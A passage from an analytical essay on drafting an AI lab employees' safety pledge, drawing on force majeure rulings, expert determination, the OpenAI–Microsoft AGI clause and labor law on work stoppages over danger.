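The 15% figure doesn't measure the value of the clause alone, because the targets had usually become less valuable and the average leaves out buyers who complained and got nothing. It is still much larger than LVMH's discount, which makes sense because the exceptions are unlikely to cover an event that affects only one company.

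### Would an uncertain pledge bring a lab to the table?

Merger parties can accept a vague trigger because each can take the other to court, and they can agree on a new price before the judge rules. A lab is not a party to its employees' pledge, so it can't ask a judge whether the trigger event has occurred, and it can't amend the text.

The lab might still want to negotiate. If the invented pledge covered any "serious failure" of a lab's safeguards, managers wouldn't know exactly how far they could go, and cautious ones would stay well clear of the limit. Signers who threatened to stop work would also risk two months' pay, so the lab would have some reason to believe they were sincere, just as a buyer has some reason to believe a seller that pays to sue. The lab could then offer to restore a safeguard or let in an inspector if they stayed at work.

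How much the lab would offer to avoid a stoppage depends on how likely it thinks one is. Suppose 60 days without the signers would cost the lab $200 million. If managers think there is a 30% chance that the signers will act, avoiding the stoppage is worth up to $60 million. If they expect the signers to argue over the word "serious" until public attention fades, and put the chance at 5%, it is worth only up to $10 million. Uncertainty about where the limit lies can make a lab careful, but doubt that the signers will act makes it less careful.

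The second kind of uncertainty is likely to dominate. A buyer has a strong reason to speak up about a real MAE, because ignoring it means overpaying, perhaps by billions. But a signer who ignores a real trigger event keeps her salary, and under a vague pledge she can honestly say she didn't think the failure was serious. Stopping work means giving up pay, which would discourage false alarms but also justified stoppages. Vague wording without an adjudicator would therefore mostly produce missed triggers.

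People can meet or avoid a precise test on purpose, as the Hovnanian case showed. *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (Thomas, 2023) suggests keeping the vague term and adding precise illustrations when the other side could get around a precise term. The pledge could cover any serious failure of the required safeguards, "including the use of a model at the highest risk level for more than seven days without them". Signers would find it hard to deny that eight days of such use was a breach, and six days could still count as a serious failure if somebody had the authority to decide that it did.

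Drafters of a pledge should be more careful about copying the exceptions. Merger contracts excuse a seller from events it couldn't control because the clause is meant to influence the seller's behavior. If signers mainly want to punish carelessness, they could likewise exclude a breach by outside hackers. If they want to stop work whenever a model is dangerous, it shouldn't matter whose fault the breach was or whether the other two labs had the same problem.

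The signers would also need negotiators. Tiffany's board could approve a lower price and put it to the shareholders, but a lab that made 500 signers an offer might get 500 different replies. The pledge could name a few people to receive offers, set a deadline of perhaps ten days, and state what they may accept, such as restored safeguards confirmed by an outside inspector. It would have to say whether their acceptance releases everyone, because otherwise the lab could make the concession and still lose some staff for two months.

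## Force majeure: one party declares the event and defends the claim later

Contracts for goods, shipping and energy usually contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. Lewis Silkin's *Force majeure clauses and accepting non-contractual performance* (2024) calls these clauses staples of almost every commercial contract. The affected party decides for itself that the event has occurred, because a company whose paper mill floods overnight can't wait for a committee vote or a trial before it stops deliveries. A court or arbitrator examines that decision only if the other side objects.

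### Stop first, prove it later

Suppose the mill has promised a publisher $100,000 worth of paper a month. After the flood, events usually run in this order:

1. The mill's managers decide that the clause covers the flood.
2. They send the publisher a notice describing the flood and its likely effect on deliveries.
3. The mill stops delivering. It needs nobody's permission.
4. It repairs the damage and resumes deliveries when it can.
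5. The publisher accepts the excuse or brings a claim, either in court or before arbitrators, who are private judges that the parties have agreed to use.
6. If there is a claim, the mill has to prove that it met the requirements of the clause.

Meanwhile the publisher buys its paper elsewhere for $130,000 a month. If the mill is closed for three months, the publisher is $90,000 worse off. The publisher bears that loss if the mill was entitled to stop; otherwise the mill owes it the money.

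The burden of proof is on the party that stopped, as it was on Fresenius, but the mill may never have to meet it, because the publisher may decide that $90,000 isn't worth a lawsuit. This arrangement makes missed triggers unlikely, because the party that knows most about the event can act on it alone. In return, it allows more false alarms, which damages are meant to discourage and compensate for.

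Most clauses have five requirements. The contract must cover the kind of event, the event must be outside the party's control, and it must have caused the failure to perform. The party must also give notice in time and make reasonable efforts to overcome the problem.

### Does the clause cover the event?

In June 2019 the auction house Phillips agreed to auction a painting by Rudolf Stingel the following May and guaranteed its owner, JN Contemporary Art, at least $5 million. JN borrowed money relying on the guarantee, according to Wharton Magazine's *Case Study*. Then the pandemic closed New York's auction rooms, and Phillips used its force majeure clause to end the agreement.

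The clause listed natural disasters but not pandemics. The trial judge held that Covid-19 was a natural disaster. JN objected that the virus might have been engineered in a Chinese laboratory and leaked, in which case it wouldn't be natural. The clause also covered circumstances beyond the parties' "reasonable control". According to SDNY Blog's *Second Circuit*, the appeal court avoided JN's argument in 2022 by holding that the pandemic was such a circumstance, wherever the virus came from.

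Phillips's force majeure defense succeeded, but HHR Art Law (2022) found that the defense had failed in most of the pandemic cases decided by then. Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022) explains that New York courts usually apply force majeure clauses only to the events they list. Few clauses written before 2020 listed pandemics.

The drafters of a pledge could easily create a problem like JN's. If the trigger were a "deliberate" breach of a lab's safety policy, the adjudicator would have to determine what the lab's managers intended, even if signers cared only that the safeguards were off. Adding a general phrase after the list of events avoids some of these disputes but makes it harder for signers to tell what they have promised.

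### Did the event cause the failure?

On 5 November 2015, the Fundão dam in Brazil burst and halted production at an iron ore mine. A Malaysian company, Limbungan, had agreed to supply ore pellets for the shipowner Classic Maritime to carry to Malaysia. It failed to provide seven cargoes between July 2015 and June 2016. According to UK P&I Club's *Classic Maritime Inc v Limbungan Makmur SDN BHD & Anor* (2019), Limbungan had no defense for the first two and defended the other five by relying on a clause that covered "accidents at the mine".

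The dam burst was an accident at the mine, but the trial judge found that Limbungan wouldn't have supplied the five cargoes even if the dam had held. The English Court of Appeal agreed in 2019 that this defeated the excuse, because the clause required Limbungan to show that it could and would have performed if the accident hadn't happened.

The trial judge refused Classic substantial damages because the burst dam would have stopped Limbungan from supplying the ore even if it had been willing to. Haynes Boone's *Classic Maritime Inc. v Limbungan SDN BHD & Anor* observes that, in practice, this meant the accident excused Limbungan. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on damages, holding that Classic was entitled to the value of the cargoes it had been promised, and Classic recovered just under $20 million. A party can therefore owe full damages even when a real event of a kind listed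 in its contract has occurred.

This result depends on the contract's wording. *Classic Maritime Inc v Limbungan Makmur SDN BHD*, published by 7KBW, the chambers of the shipowner's barristers, notes that drafters can choose whether to require this proof of causation and should state their choice explicitly. Fresenius's merger contract, by contrast, let Fresenius leave the deal whatever its motive.

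A pledge would work better on terms like Fresenius's, with the signers' motives treated as irrelevant. Some signers will be tired of their jobs, and a few may already have an offer from a start-up when the trigger event occurs. An adjudicator can't examine the motives of 500 people, and doesn't need to, because those motives don't change the danger from the model.

### Was the notice in time?

Notice gives the other party a chance to find another supplier and to check the claim while the evidence is fresh. Whether a party loses a valid excuse by giving notice late depends on the contract's wording. In the leading English case, *Bremer v. Vanden Avenne* (1978), a seller could not ship soybean meal because of an American export embargo. One clause required the seller to inform the buyer "without delay". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the excuse under that clause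 did not depend on prompt notice. A neighboring clause set deadlines in days, and the court held that the seller had to meet those exactly.

A strict deadline for reporting a breach would be risky in a pledge. An engineer who learns of a breach may need weeks to decide whether to report it, and a lab that kept a breach quiet until the deadline passed would escape the consequences. Drafters who want a deadline could count it from the day a signer learns of the breach rather than the day it happened, and could let the panel excuse a delay that did no harm.

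### What counts as a reasonable effort?

The shipowner MUR agreed in June 2016 to carry cargoes for RTI for two years, with payment in US dollars. On 6 April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, which made dollar payments difficult. MUR declared force majeure within days and stopped providing ships. The contract's force majeure clause covered only events that MUR could not overcome by "reasonable endeavors".

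RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of converting them, so MUR would have ended up with the same number of dollars (Hausfeld, *When push comes to shove*, 2024). MUR refused, and RTI claimed the extra cost of hiring other ships.

The arbitrators decided for RTI, the High Court for MUR, and the Court of Appeal for RTI. In May 2024, six years after the notice, the UK Supreme Court unanimously decided for MUR. It held that reasonable efforts meant efforts to perform the contract as written, and the contract required payment in dollars. Gatehouse Chambers' *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) points out that this holds even if the substitute would achieve the same result and harm nobody, and that the decision applies to commercial contracts generally.

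The rule gives certainty, because a party that has to decide within days whether it may stop can read its own contract but can't know how a judge will later rate a substitute. But the rule can also waste money, as it arguably did here.

Signers would face the same problem if a lab answered a notice by offering a safeguard other than the one in its policy. Under the Supreme Court's approach, they could refuse it and stay out, even if it were just as good. If they want to be able to accept substitutes, the pledge has to give that power to somebody, such as the negotiators mentioned earlier.

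### A pause, with an exit if it lasts

Force majeure normally suspends a duty without ending it. MUR could stop providing ships while the obstacle lasted, but the contract stayed in force. The mill has to deliver paper again once it is dry.

Many clauses also let one or both parties end the contract if the event lasts beyond a stated period, often several months. Otherwise a publisher could wait years for a mill that might never reopen, unable to commit to a new supplier. Unusually, the Phillips clause let the auction house terminate at once. Suspension, the ordinary remedy, does less harm when the declaration turns out to be wrong, because the parties can still resume the deal.

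### One late gas plant and several tribunals

Venture Global, an American gas exporter, gave its customers force majeure notices and then argued over the notices for years. Its Calcasieu Pass plant in Louisiana cools natural gas into a liquid that ships can carry. Shell, BP and other buyers had signed long-term contracts for the gas, with deliveries to start only when the plant began "commercial operations". Until then, the company could sell to anyone whatever the plant produced during testing.

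The plant exported its first cargo in March 2022, just after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sharply raised gas prices. Venture Global sold its test cargoes at those prices while its long-term customers waited for gas at the much lower prices they had agreed. The company blamed the delay on faulty equipment in the plant's power station and sent customers force majeure notices that extended the start date. It did not announce commercial operations until 15 April 2025. By then it had loaded more than 440 cargoes, and it reported over $19 billion in gas revenue for 2022 to 2024, according to S&P Global (2025).

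A Shell executive said in September 2023 that it was "simply not credible" to sell 185 cargoes and deny being in commercial operation, as S&P Global (2023) reported. Venture Global replied that its contracts allowed it to do exactly that. Seven buyers are understood to have started arbitrations. The reported rulings turned mainly on whether the company should have declared commercial operations sooner, more than on the force majeure clause itself. Four results are known, and they split evenly:

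| Buyer | Result made public | Winner | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | August 2025 | Venture Global | No breach in failing to declare commercial operations in October 2022 |
| BP | October 2025 | BP | Declared too late, and did not act as a "reasonable and prudent operator" |
| Repsol | January 2026 | Venture Global | Acted as a "reasonable and prudent operator" |
| Galp | October 2026 | Galp | Breach by delaying the declaration |

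The Shell case is the best documented, because Shell asked a New York court to cancel the award. The judge described the arbitration in *Shell NA LNG LLC v Venture Global Calcasieu Pass, LLC* (Cohen, 2026). Shell's contract defined commercial operations by three conditions: the whole plant was complete and tested, it could meet all the seller's obligations, and the seller had notified the buyer. Shell argued that Venture Global should have declared commercial operations on 24 October 2022.

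The three arbitrators heard 26 witnesses over two weeks. One was an independent engineer whom Venture Global had hired to write monthly progress reports. He testified that a declaration in October 2022 would have been premature, which matched his reports from that time. The arbitrators found him honest and credible, though they also had other reasons for their unanimous decision. Shell suspected that Venture Global had influenced his reports and asked for its correspondence with him. The arbitrators refused the request twice, and Cohen also refused it in March 2026.

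The BP and Repsol rulings are harder to reconcile, since the tribunals applied the same phrase to the same company's conduct and reached opposite answers. The contracts might have differed. Venture Global's chief executive told investors after the Shell ruling that the remaining cases involved "the same contracts and facts", but Bracewell (2026) cautions that outsiders don't know whether the terms were identical. Enyo Law's *Divergent outcomes in LNG arbitrations* assumes the chief executive is right and suggests that the Shell and BP tribunals read the contract differently, or that the parties argued their cases differently. For example, a buyer has less to prove if it says the plant was ready by a later date than October 2022.

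Some disagreement is likely even without such differences. Suppose each tribunal has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of the others. The chance that four of them all agree is

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 41%.

For seven tribunals it is about 21%. So competent, honest arbitrators who hear the same dispute separately will usually produce a split.

The contradictory awards can all stand, because arbitrators don't have to follow each other's decisions and American courts don't cancel an award just because it is wrong. Cohen quoted an earlier ruling that a "barely colorable justification" is enough to save an award.

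A single ruling for every buyer, like those of the swap committees, would have treated them alike but would not have made the average buyer more likely to get the right answer. If tribunals are right 80% of the time, separate hearings would give one buyer in five the wrong answer on average, while a single hearing would give every buyer the wrong answer one time in five. Companies claiming money can accept either arrangement, but a stoppage would fail if half the signers were told the trigger had occurred and half were told it had not.

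The case also shows how much a party gains when its own view of the facts applies until somebody overrules it. Shell began its arbitration in May 2023, and by the time it lost, the plant had already started normal deliveries. BP won, but the only remedy left for the missed years was money. Its latest claim is for more than $3.7 billion (LNG Prime, *BP seeks more than $3.7 billion in damages from Venture Global*). Galp has to wait for a hearing in 2027 or 2028 to learn how much it will receive, which will be at most $170 million according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026).

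Limits like Galp's weaken the deterrent that the design depends on, because a party that will pay little for being wrong has less reason to be careful. The $170 million is less than 1% of the gas revenue that Venture Global reported for 2022 to 2024. Buyers who challenge a declaration also risk having to pay the seller's legal costs, and the tribunal ordered Shell to pay Venture Global's.

Commercial operations could not begin under Shell's contract until the seller announced them, and the seller earned more by waiting. A pledge that takes effect when a lab announces that a model has reached the lab's highest risk level has the same weakness. Drafters could have the pledge also take effect when the lab's own policy required the announcement, and let signers give notice that this has happened.

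### Who would pay for a false alarm by signers?

If signers could declare a breach first and defend the claim later, they could stop work the day after they learned of it, without persuading a supermajority or waiting for an investigation. But a supplier that wrongly declares force majeure has to compensate the other side. Signers who wrongly declared a breach would owe the lab no damages under the pledge, because they promised the lab nothing in it.

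Lost wages would be the closest substitute, but a poor one. Signers lose them whether they are right or wrong, so the loss discourages justified stoppages as much as mistaken ones. If each of the 500 signers would earn $30,000 during the 60-day stoppage, a signer who is 90% sure of the breach expects to lose the same $30,000 as one who is 50% sure.

A fund could correct this by repaying the wages only if an adjudicator later confirmed the trigger event. The signer who is 90% sure would then expect to lose $3,000, and the one who is 50% sure $15,000. Signers would then be much closer to the flooded mill, which pays only if it was wrong. The fund would need up to $15 million, and somebody would have to raise it before the pledge opened. The fund would also give signers a financial interest in having the event confirmed, so they shouldn't make the final decision.

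Employers could also dismiss people, and they may not wait to find out who was right. (The law protects some workers who stop work first over a danger, as a later section explains.) If the first notice turned out to be a false alarm, signers would lose credibility and fewer people would respond to the second.

### Notice, grounds and a temporary stoppage

A pledge could borrow the first steps of force majeure and still have a panel to check the claim. Under the invented pledge, a notice might look like this:

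> Lab A has used a model at its highest risk level since 3 March without the monitoring its policy requires. Our evidence is the lab's published test report and statements from two employees. Signers will stop capability work for up to ten days from tomorrow while the panel decides.

One notice for all signers would give them a common start date and a single claim to judge. If everyone could declare separately, they would end up like the gas buyers, some of whom relied on October and others on the following spring. Requiring perhaps 20 signers to support a notice would stop one person from triggering the pledge for 500 people, but it would also add a few days' delay and make leaks more likely.

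The stated grounds would define the question the panel has to decide. The lab would know exactly what to answer or repair, and signers could see how strong the evidence was before they gave up any pay. Stating the grounds would also prevent the organizers from quietly replacing a weak allegation with a new one after people had walked out. The panel should still admit new evidence about the same breach, since the people who write the notice will rarely have seen the lab's records.

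The ten-day limit would make a mistake cheaper, though how far it should lower the standard of proof depends on when the harm would occur. Take a signer who thinks that a false alarm and a missed trigger are equally bad, and so would want to be 50% sure before a 60-day stoppage. If ten days cost a sixth as much as 60, and most of the danger falls in the first few days, the threshold for stopping temporarily drops to

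(1/6) ÷ (1/6 + 1) ≈ 14%.

If the danger is spread evenly over the 60 days, waiting ten days for the panel also risks only a sixth of the harm, and the threshold stays at 50%. Declaring first is therefore most useful for fast dangers, such as a model that could escape its test environment this week. The calculation also assumes that signers' losses grow with the length of the stoppage, which is false if the lab dismisses people on the first morning.

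After the panel has confirmed the trigger event, the invented pledge could also follow force majeure by having the stoppage last only until an outside inspector confirms that the lab has restored the missing safeguard. The pledge now requires a 60-day stoppage whatever the lab does, so restoring the safeguard on the third day would not shorten it. The change would give the lab a reason to hurry. The 60 days could then be the maximum, after which signers would be free to return to work or resign.

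## Expert panels, and the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

An outside inspector who confirms that a lab has restored a safeguard would be doing something close to what contract lawyers call expert determination. Both sides agree in advance to put a narrow question to a specialist, such as an accountant or an engineer, and to accept the answer. The answer binds them except in rare cases, such as fraud or, under many contracts, an obvious error. Companies use the method to value shares, check whether a machine meets its specification, and settle the final price of a merger.

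### Adjusting the price after a merger

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $50 million for a chain of bakeries, assuming it will have $5 million of working capital on the day the sale closes. (Working capital is roughly cash, inventory and unpaid customer bills, minus what the chain owes.) If the actual figure is higher or lower, the price rises or falls by the difference. A few weeks after closing, the buyer's accountants arrive at $3 million, while the seller insists on $5 million. They disagree only about a $2 million debt that a hotel group owes the chain, which the buyer doesn't expect the group to pay.

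Each side sends a written argument, and then a reply, to the accounting firm named in the contract. The firm decides that the debt is worth $1.5 million, so the price falls by only $500,000. Some contracts then divide the firm's fee according to how much each side lost. The buyer was wrong about $1.5 million of the disputed $2 million, so it would pay three-quarters of the fee. This gives both sides a reason not to start with an extreme figure.

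A real dispute went less smoothly. Informa, a British company, agreed in 2016 to buy the American publisher Penton for about $1.56 billion, and the two sides later disagreed about $40 million of tax deductions. Informa calculated that it owed the sellers about $600,000, while they put the amount at about $16 million. The contract referred such questions to Ernst & Young, "acting as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator". The firm had 45 days to answer, without hearing witnesses. Both sides agreed on the wording of the question and on which accountants should answer it. But the sellers thought term sheets from the negotiations supported their case and wanted the accountants to read them, and Informa objected.

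The sellers sued in November 2017. In July 2018 the judge, who later decided *Akorn*, ruled that the accountants could not read the term sheets (Laster, 2018, *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC and Informa USA, Inc*). By then the two sides had spent more than seven months disputing what the accountants could look at, and nobody had answered the tax question.

### How experts differ from arbitrators

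An arbitrator can rule on a whole dispute, including the law, and order a remedy, while an expert answers only the question in the contract. In Delaware, an arbitrator can also decide what evidence to consider. Many deal lawyers seem to assume that an expert determination is just an arbitration "with stripes", as Weil's *Post-Closing Purchase Price Adjustment Mechanics* puts it, but the difference decided the Penton case. Laster held that Ernst & Young, as an expert, could not interpret the contract, even to work out what it could read, because nothing in the contract gave it that power.

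He relied partly on *Chicago Bridge v. Westinghouse* (2017), in which a buyer wanted an auditor to decide whether the seller's past accounts had followed accounting rules. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor had no authority to do so. The contract gave the auditor 30 days to decide from written arguments alone, which is enough to settle a few disputed figures but not a dispute over years of accounts.

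An arbitrator also normally hears evidence with both sides present, whereas experts can use what they already know and investigate for themselves, unless the contract forbids it, as Penton's did. Laster describes a 1910 case in which engineers valued Omaha's waterworks after examining the company's books without anyone from the city present. The US Supreme Court upheld the valuation, although the same conduct would have invalidated an arbitration. A lab might accept an inspector who works alone more readily than a hearing with its employees' representatives, but signers would then have to trust an inspection they couldn't watch.

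Courts also review an expert's decision differently from an arbitrator's. Statutes tell judges when to enforce or cancel an arbitrator's award, but an expert's answer binds only because the parties promised to accept it. England has no such statute for experts, as Haynes Boone notes, so judges there rely on earlier cases. Laster cites a survey of American states, which found that 24 still distinguished experts from arbitrators and 22 no longer did.

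A recent English case shows how hard it is to overturn an expert's decision. The football club West Ham United plays at the London Stadium under a 99-year agreement, which entitled the public body that leases out the stadium to a payment after certain share sales. In 2021 an investor acquired 27% of the club's parent company through two linked transactions. The two sides disagreed about how much was due, and an expert decided the amount. In 2025 the High Court found obvious errors in his decision and ordered the public body to repay £3.6 million, according to Bird & Bird's *Victory for West Ham*. The Court of Appeal unanimously restored the expert's decision in February 2026, as CMS's *VAR* reports.

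The contract made the expert's answer final unless it contained a "manifest error". English judges read this narrowly. In a 2021 dispute over working capital, similar to the bakery example, the buyer argued that only a "howler" should count. The judge agreed, because otherwise every disappointed party would go to court, according to National Law Review's *English Court Clarifies Grounds for Challenge to Expert Determinations*. The mistake must be so plain as to "admit of no difference of opinion". RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* points out that an expert's answer can therefore stand even if the judge would have read the contract differently. Without a manifest error exception, even a plain mistake binds both sides if the expert followed instructions and there was no fraud. Lord Justice Phillips set out that rule in the West Ham case, according to Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding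 Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)*.

In the West Ham case the expert's reading of the contract stood, while in Penton the judge decided for himself what the contract meant. The drafters of a pledge must settle in advance whose reading is final, because signers could have the same dispute as in Penton and would have no judge to resolve it. If an engineer is to decide whether a lab "uses" a model, the pledge should state that the engineer's reading of the word is final, and list the documents the engineer may consult.

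### A trigger event about AI itself

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks. Microsoft invested in July 2019 under a deal that would not cover AGI, and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

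The 36-page contract from that year became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a statement from OpenAI's website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI."

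The board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, so it had a reason to keep AGI from a commercial partner. But Microsoft went on to invest more than $13 billion. TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* describes the clause as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could invoke.

The definition was of little help in checking a declaration. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at all office work but no manual work, and office work accounts for 45% of hours worked and 60% of pay. The system then outperforms humans at most work as measured by pay, but not by hours. The result also depends on whether "humans" means the average worker or the best one.

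In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes an account of the documents, which the news site The Information had seen. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an extra condition, on top of outperforming humans.

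The words "ability to generate" make the test depend on a forecast, even though a sum of money looks much easier to check. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Anyone who applied the test before then would have had to predict the earnings of a new kind of product many years ahead, without anything like the FDA's enforcement record to base the prediction on.

### Six months with an expert panel

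In 2025 the two companies fell out over the clause. According to an account that OODA Loop passed on, OpenAI's executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and it had leverage because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure as a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that the negotiations took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring.

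On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise in which it would still be the one to declare AGI, but "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not define AGI, name the panel's members, or explain how they would be chosen or reach a decision.

The companies also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. But its exclusive rights would last only until AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI, although the payments would be spread over a longer period.

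OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI too early, and the panel protected Microsoft against that. The panel did not protect against a missed trigger, since under the published terms it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. That was tolerable because OpenAI would lose the most if AGI arrived and nobody declared it. Under an employee pledge, the lab would usually prefer to stay silent, so experts who could only verify its declarations would probably never have one to verify.

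On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that the deal between them still stood. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether AGI had been achieved were unchanged, but did not give the definition (OpenAI, 2026).

The clause ended two months later. On 27 April both companies announced an amended agreement in nearly identical words, and neither OpenAI (2026) nor Microsoft (2026) mentioned AGI or the panel. The evidence that the clause had ended is that the revenue share now continues through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both read the phrase that way. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies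 had dropped the clause and that there was no longer a panel.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of those rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

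No known public statement names anyone who sat on the panel, and OpenAI is not known to have made a declaration for it to verify. The companies did not explain why they dropped the clause, saying only that they wanted to simplify the partnership and gain flexibility and certainty.

### What the panel could not fix

The panel took away OpenAI's power to decide alone, which was an improvement for Microsoft. But its members would still have needed to know what AGI meant. The swap committees could rule on Greece within days because ISDA's definition specified what to look for, such as whether the new terms bound every bondholder. Experts with only the 2019 definition would first have had to choose whether to measure work by hours or pay, and whether to compare AI with average workers or the best ones. The losing side could then have complained that the experts had written the contract rather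 than applied it. Under the profit test, the experts would have avoided these choices but would have needed to predict OpenAI's profits.

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test, and that no test is generally accepted. If the October terms had still applied, Microsoft and OpenAI might have had to argue about whether his remark counted as a declaration, with billions of dollars in revenue payments at stake.

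OpenAI and Microsoft may have dropped the AGI clause as part of a larger trade, so its vague definition was not necessarily the reason. OpenAI also wanted to sell its products through other cloud companies, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public. Still, two rich companies with excellent lawyers had almost seven years to make this trigger event workable, and they ended up doing without it.

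### Fixed dates instead of an event

A date needs no adjudicator. Everyone will agree on when 2030 has ended, and accountants can check whether the payments have reached the cap.

A fixed date provides that certainty, but it may be far from when AGI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year from the start of 2027. If OpenAI expects to reach AGI at the end of 2028, it expects to pay $20 billion under the old clause. If Microsoft doesn't expect AGI before the end of 2034, it expects to receive at least $80 billion. Payments through 2030 would total $40 billion, so both companies would think they were giving something up. They would agree only if they valued certainty highly or gained elsewhere in the deal.

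Companies can make that trade because they are dividing money. A pledge to stop work on 1 January 2028 would also be clear, but the date, like a head count, would have no connection to danger.

A date is more useful to a pledge when combined with another condition. The October agreement ended Microsoft's research rights when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so a deadlocked panel could delay the result but not prevent it. Signers could instead set a deadline for a document, for example by promising to stop work if a lab has not published an outside inspector's report on its safeguards by 1 March. Anyone could check whether the report had been published, and a lab that stayed silent would trigger the pledge rather than avoid it. The pledge would have to specify who may write the report and what it must cover, or a lab could meet the deadline with a cursory report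 from a friendly consultant.

### Questions an expert could answer

Even a question that seems ideal for an expert, such as whether a model scored above 90% on a test, needs careful drafting. GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. According to AGI Society, it scored 62.7% with the organizers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, so the choice of software would have decided whether it passed a 90% threshold. A pledge that uses a score should specify the version of the test, the software around the model, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It should also say who runs the test, since a lab that wants a low score could choose a poor setup.

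The invented pledge contains some questions of this kind and some that are much broader:

| Question | Could an expert settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the model score above the stated level on the stated test? | Yes, if the pledge fixes the test conditions |
| Was the required monitoring switched on from 3 to 10 March? | Yes, with access to the lab's records |
| Does the model meet the lab's highest risk level? | Only if the lab's policy defines that level by measurable results |
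| Is the replacement safeguard as good as the missing one? | Perhaps, if the pledge states what the safeguard has to prevent |
| Is the model AGI? | No, without a much better definition |
| Is the model safe enough? | No |

Drafters could send the narrow questions to an expert, perhaps one of the outside evaluators already working inside some labs, and let the panel interpret the pledge. For example, the expert might report that the monitoring was off for seven days, and the panel would decide whether a lab that had let its own engineers run the model had "used" it. The timetable would have to be much shorter than Ernst & Young's 45 days if signers were already on a ten-day stoppage.

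Whether a model is "safe enough" depends on how much risk the signers will accept, which more expertise would not settle. An expert might be able to estimate a 15% chance that a model will cause serious harm, but some signers would stop work at that level and others only at a much higher one. They have to agree on a level among themselves before they ask an expert for the estimate.

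## How labor law judges workers who stop work because of danger

American courts and officials have long had to decide whether employees were justified in stopping work because of a danger. Many of these cases involve a contract in which the union promises not to strike while the contract lasts, and the employer agrees in return to send disputes to arbitration. If the union breaks its promise, the employer can claim damages and a judge can order the workers back to work.

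Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike, so they don't break a no-strike promise. Congress did not define that phrase or specify whether the danger has to be real.

### Falsified airflow records at a coal mine

On 15 April 1971, a worker at the Gateway coal mine in Pennsylvania noticed unusually low airflow in his section. Low airflow lets coal dust and flammable gas build up. A foreman measured 11,000 cubic feet a minute, which was above the federal minimum of 9,000 but below the normal 28,000, and the company evacuated the mine. Part of the ventilation system had collapsed between 4 and 4:30 that morning.

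The company quickly repaired the damage. Two days later, inspectors found that three foremen had recorded normal airflow for checks supposedly made between 5 and 8 a.m., after the collapse. About 200 miners voted not to work unless the company suspended all three, and the company suspended them. In late May the state let the foremen return, although they still faced criminal charges. One had retired, and the miners walked out on 1 June, when the other two were due back. The company offered arbitration a week later and the union refused.

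A trial judge ordered the miners back to work and sent the dispute to an arbitrator, but also ordered the company to keep the two foremen suspended until the arbitrator ruled. The arbitrator later let the foremen return. An appeals court sided with the miners. It observed that "the arbitrator is not staking his life on his impartial decision," and held that an honest fear of danger was enough to justify stopping work.

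In *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held that a union relying on section 502 must present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormal danger, and that an honest belief in the danger is not enough. The union's contract sent "any local trouble of any kind" to arbitration, and a promise to arbitrate a dispute normally implies a promise not to strike over it. Without the evidence requirement, the justices reasoned, anyone who honestly distrusted a supervisor could walk out, and judges would have to guess at workers' motives.

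The justices doubted that the foremen's dishonesty was enough, but they didn't have to decide, because the suspensions had already removed any danger. Signers could easily have similar evidence. Suppose an engineer discovers that managers faked a model's monitoring logs for one night in March, but the monitoring has worked ever since. The fake logs are a good reason to distrust the managers, but under *Gateway Coal* they are weak evidence of a present danger. Fabricated records counted for more in the Akorn case because the seller had vouched for what it told the regulator.

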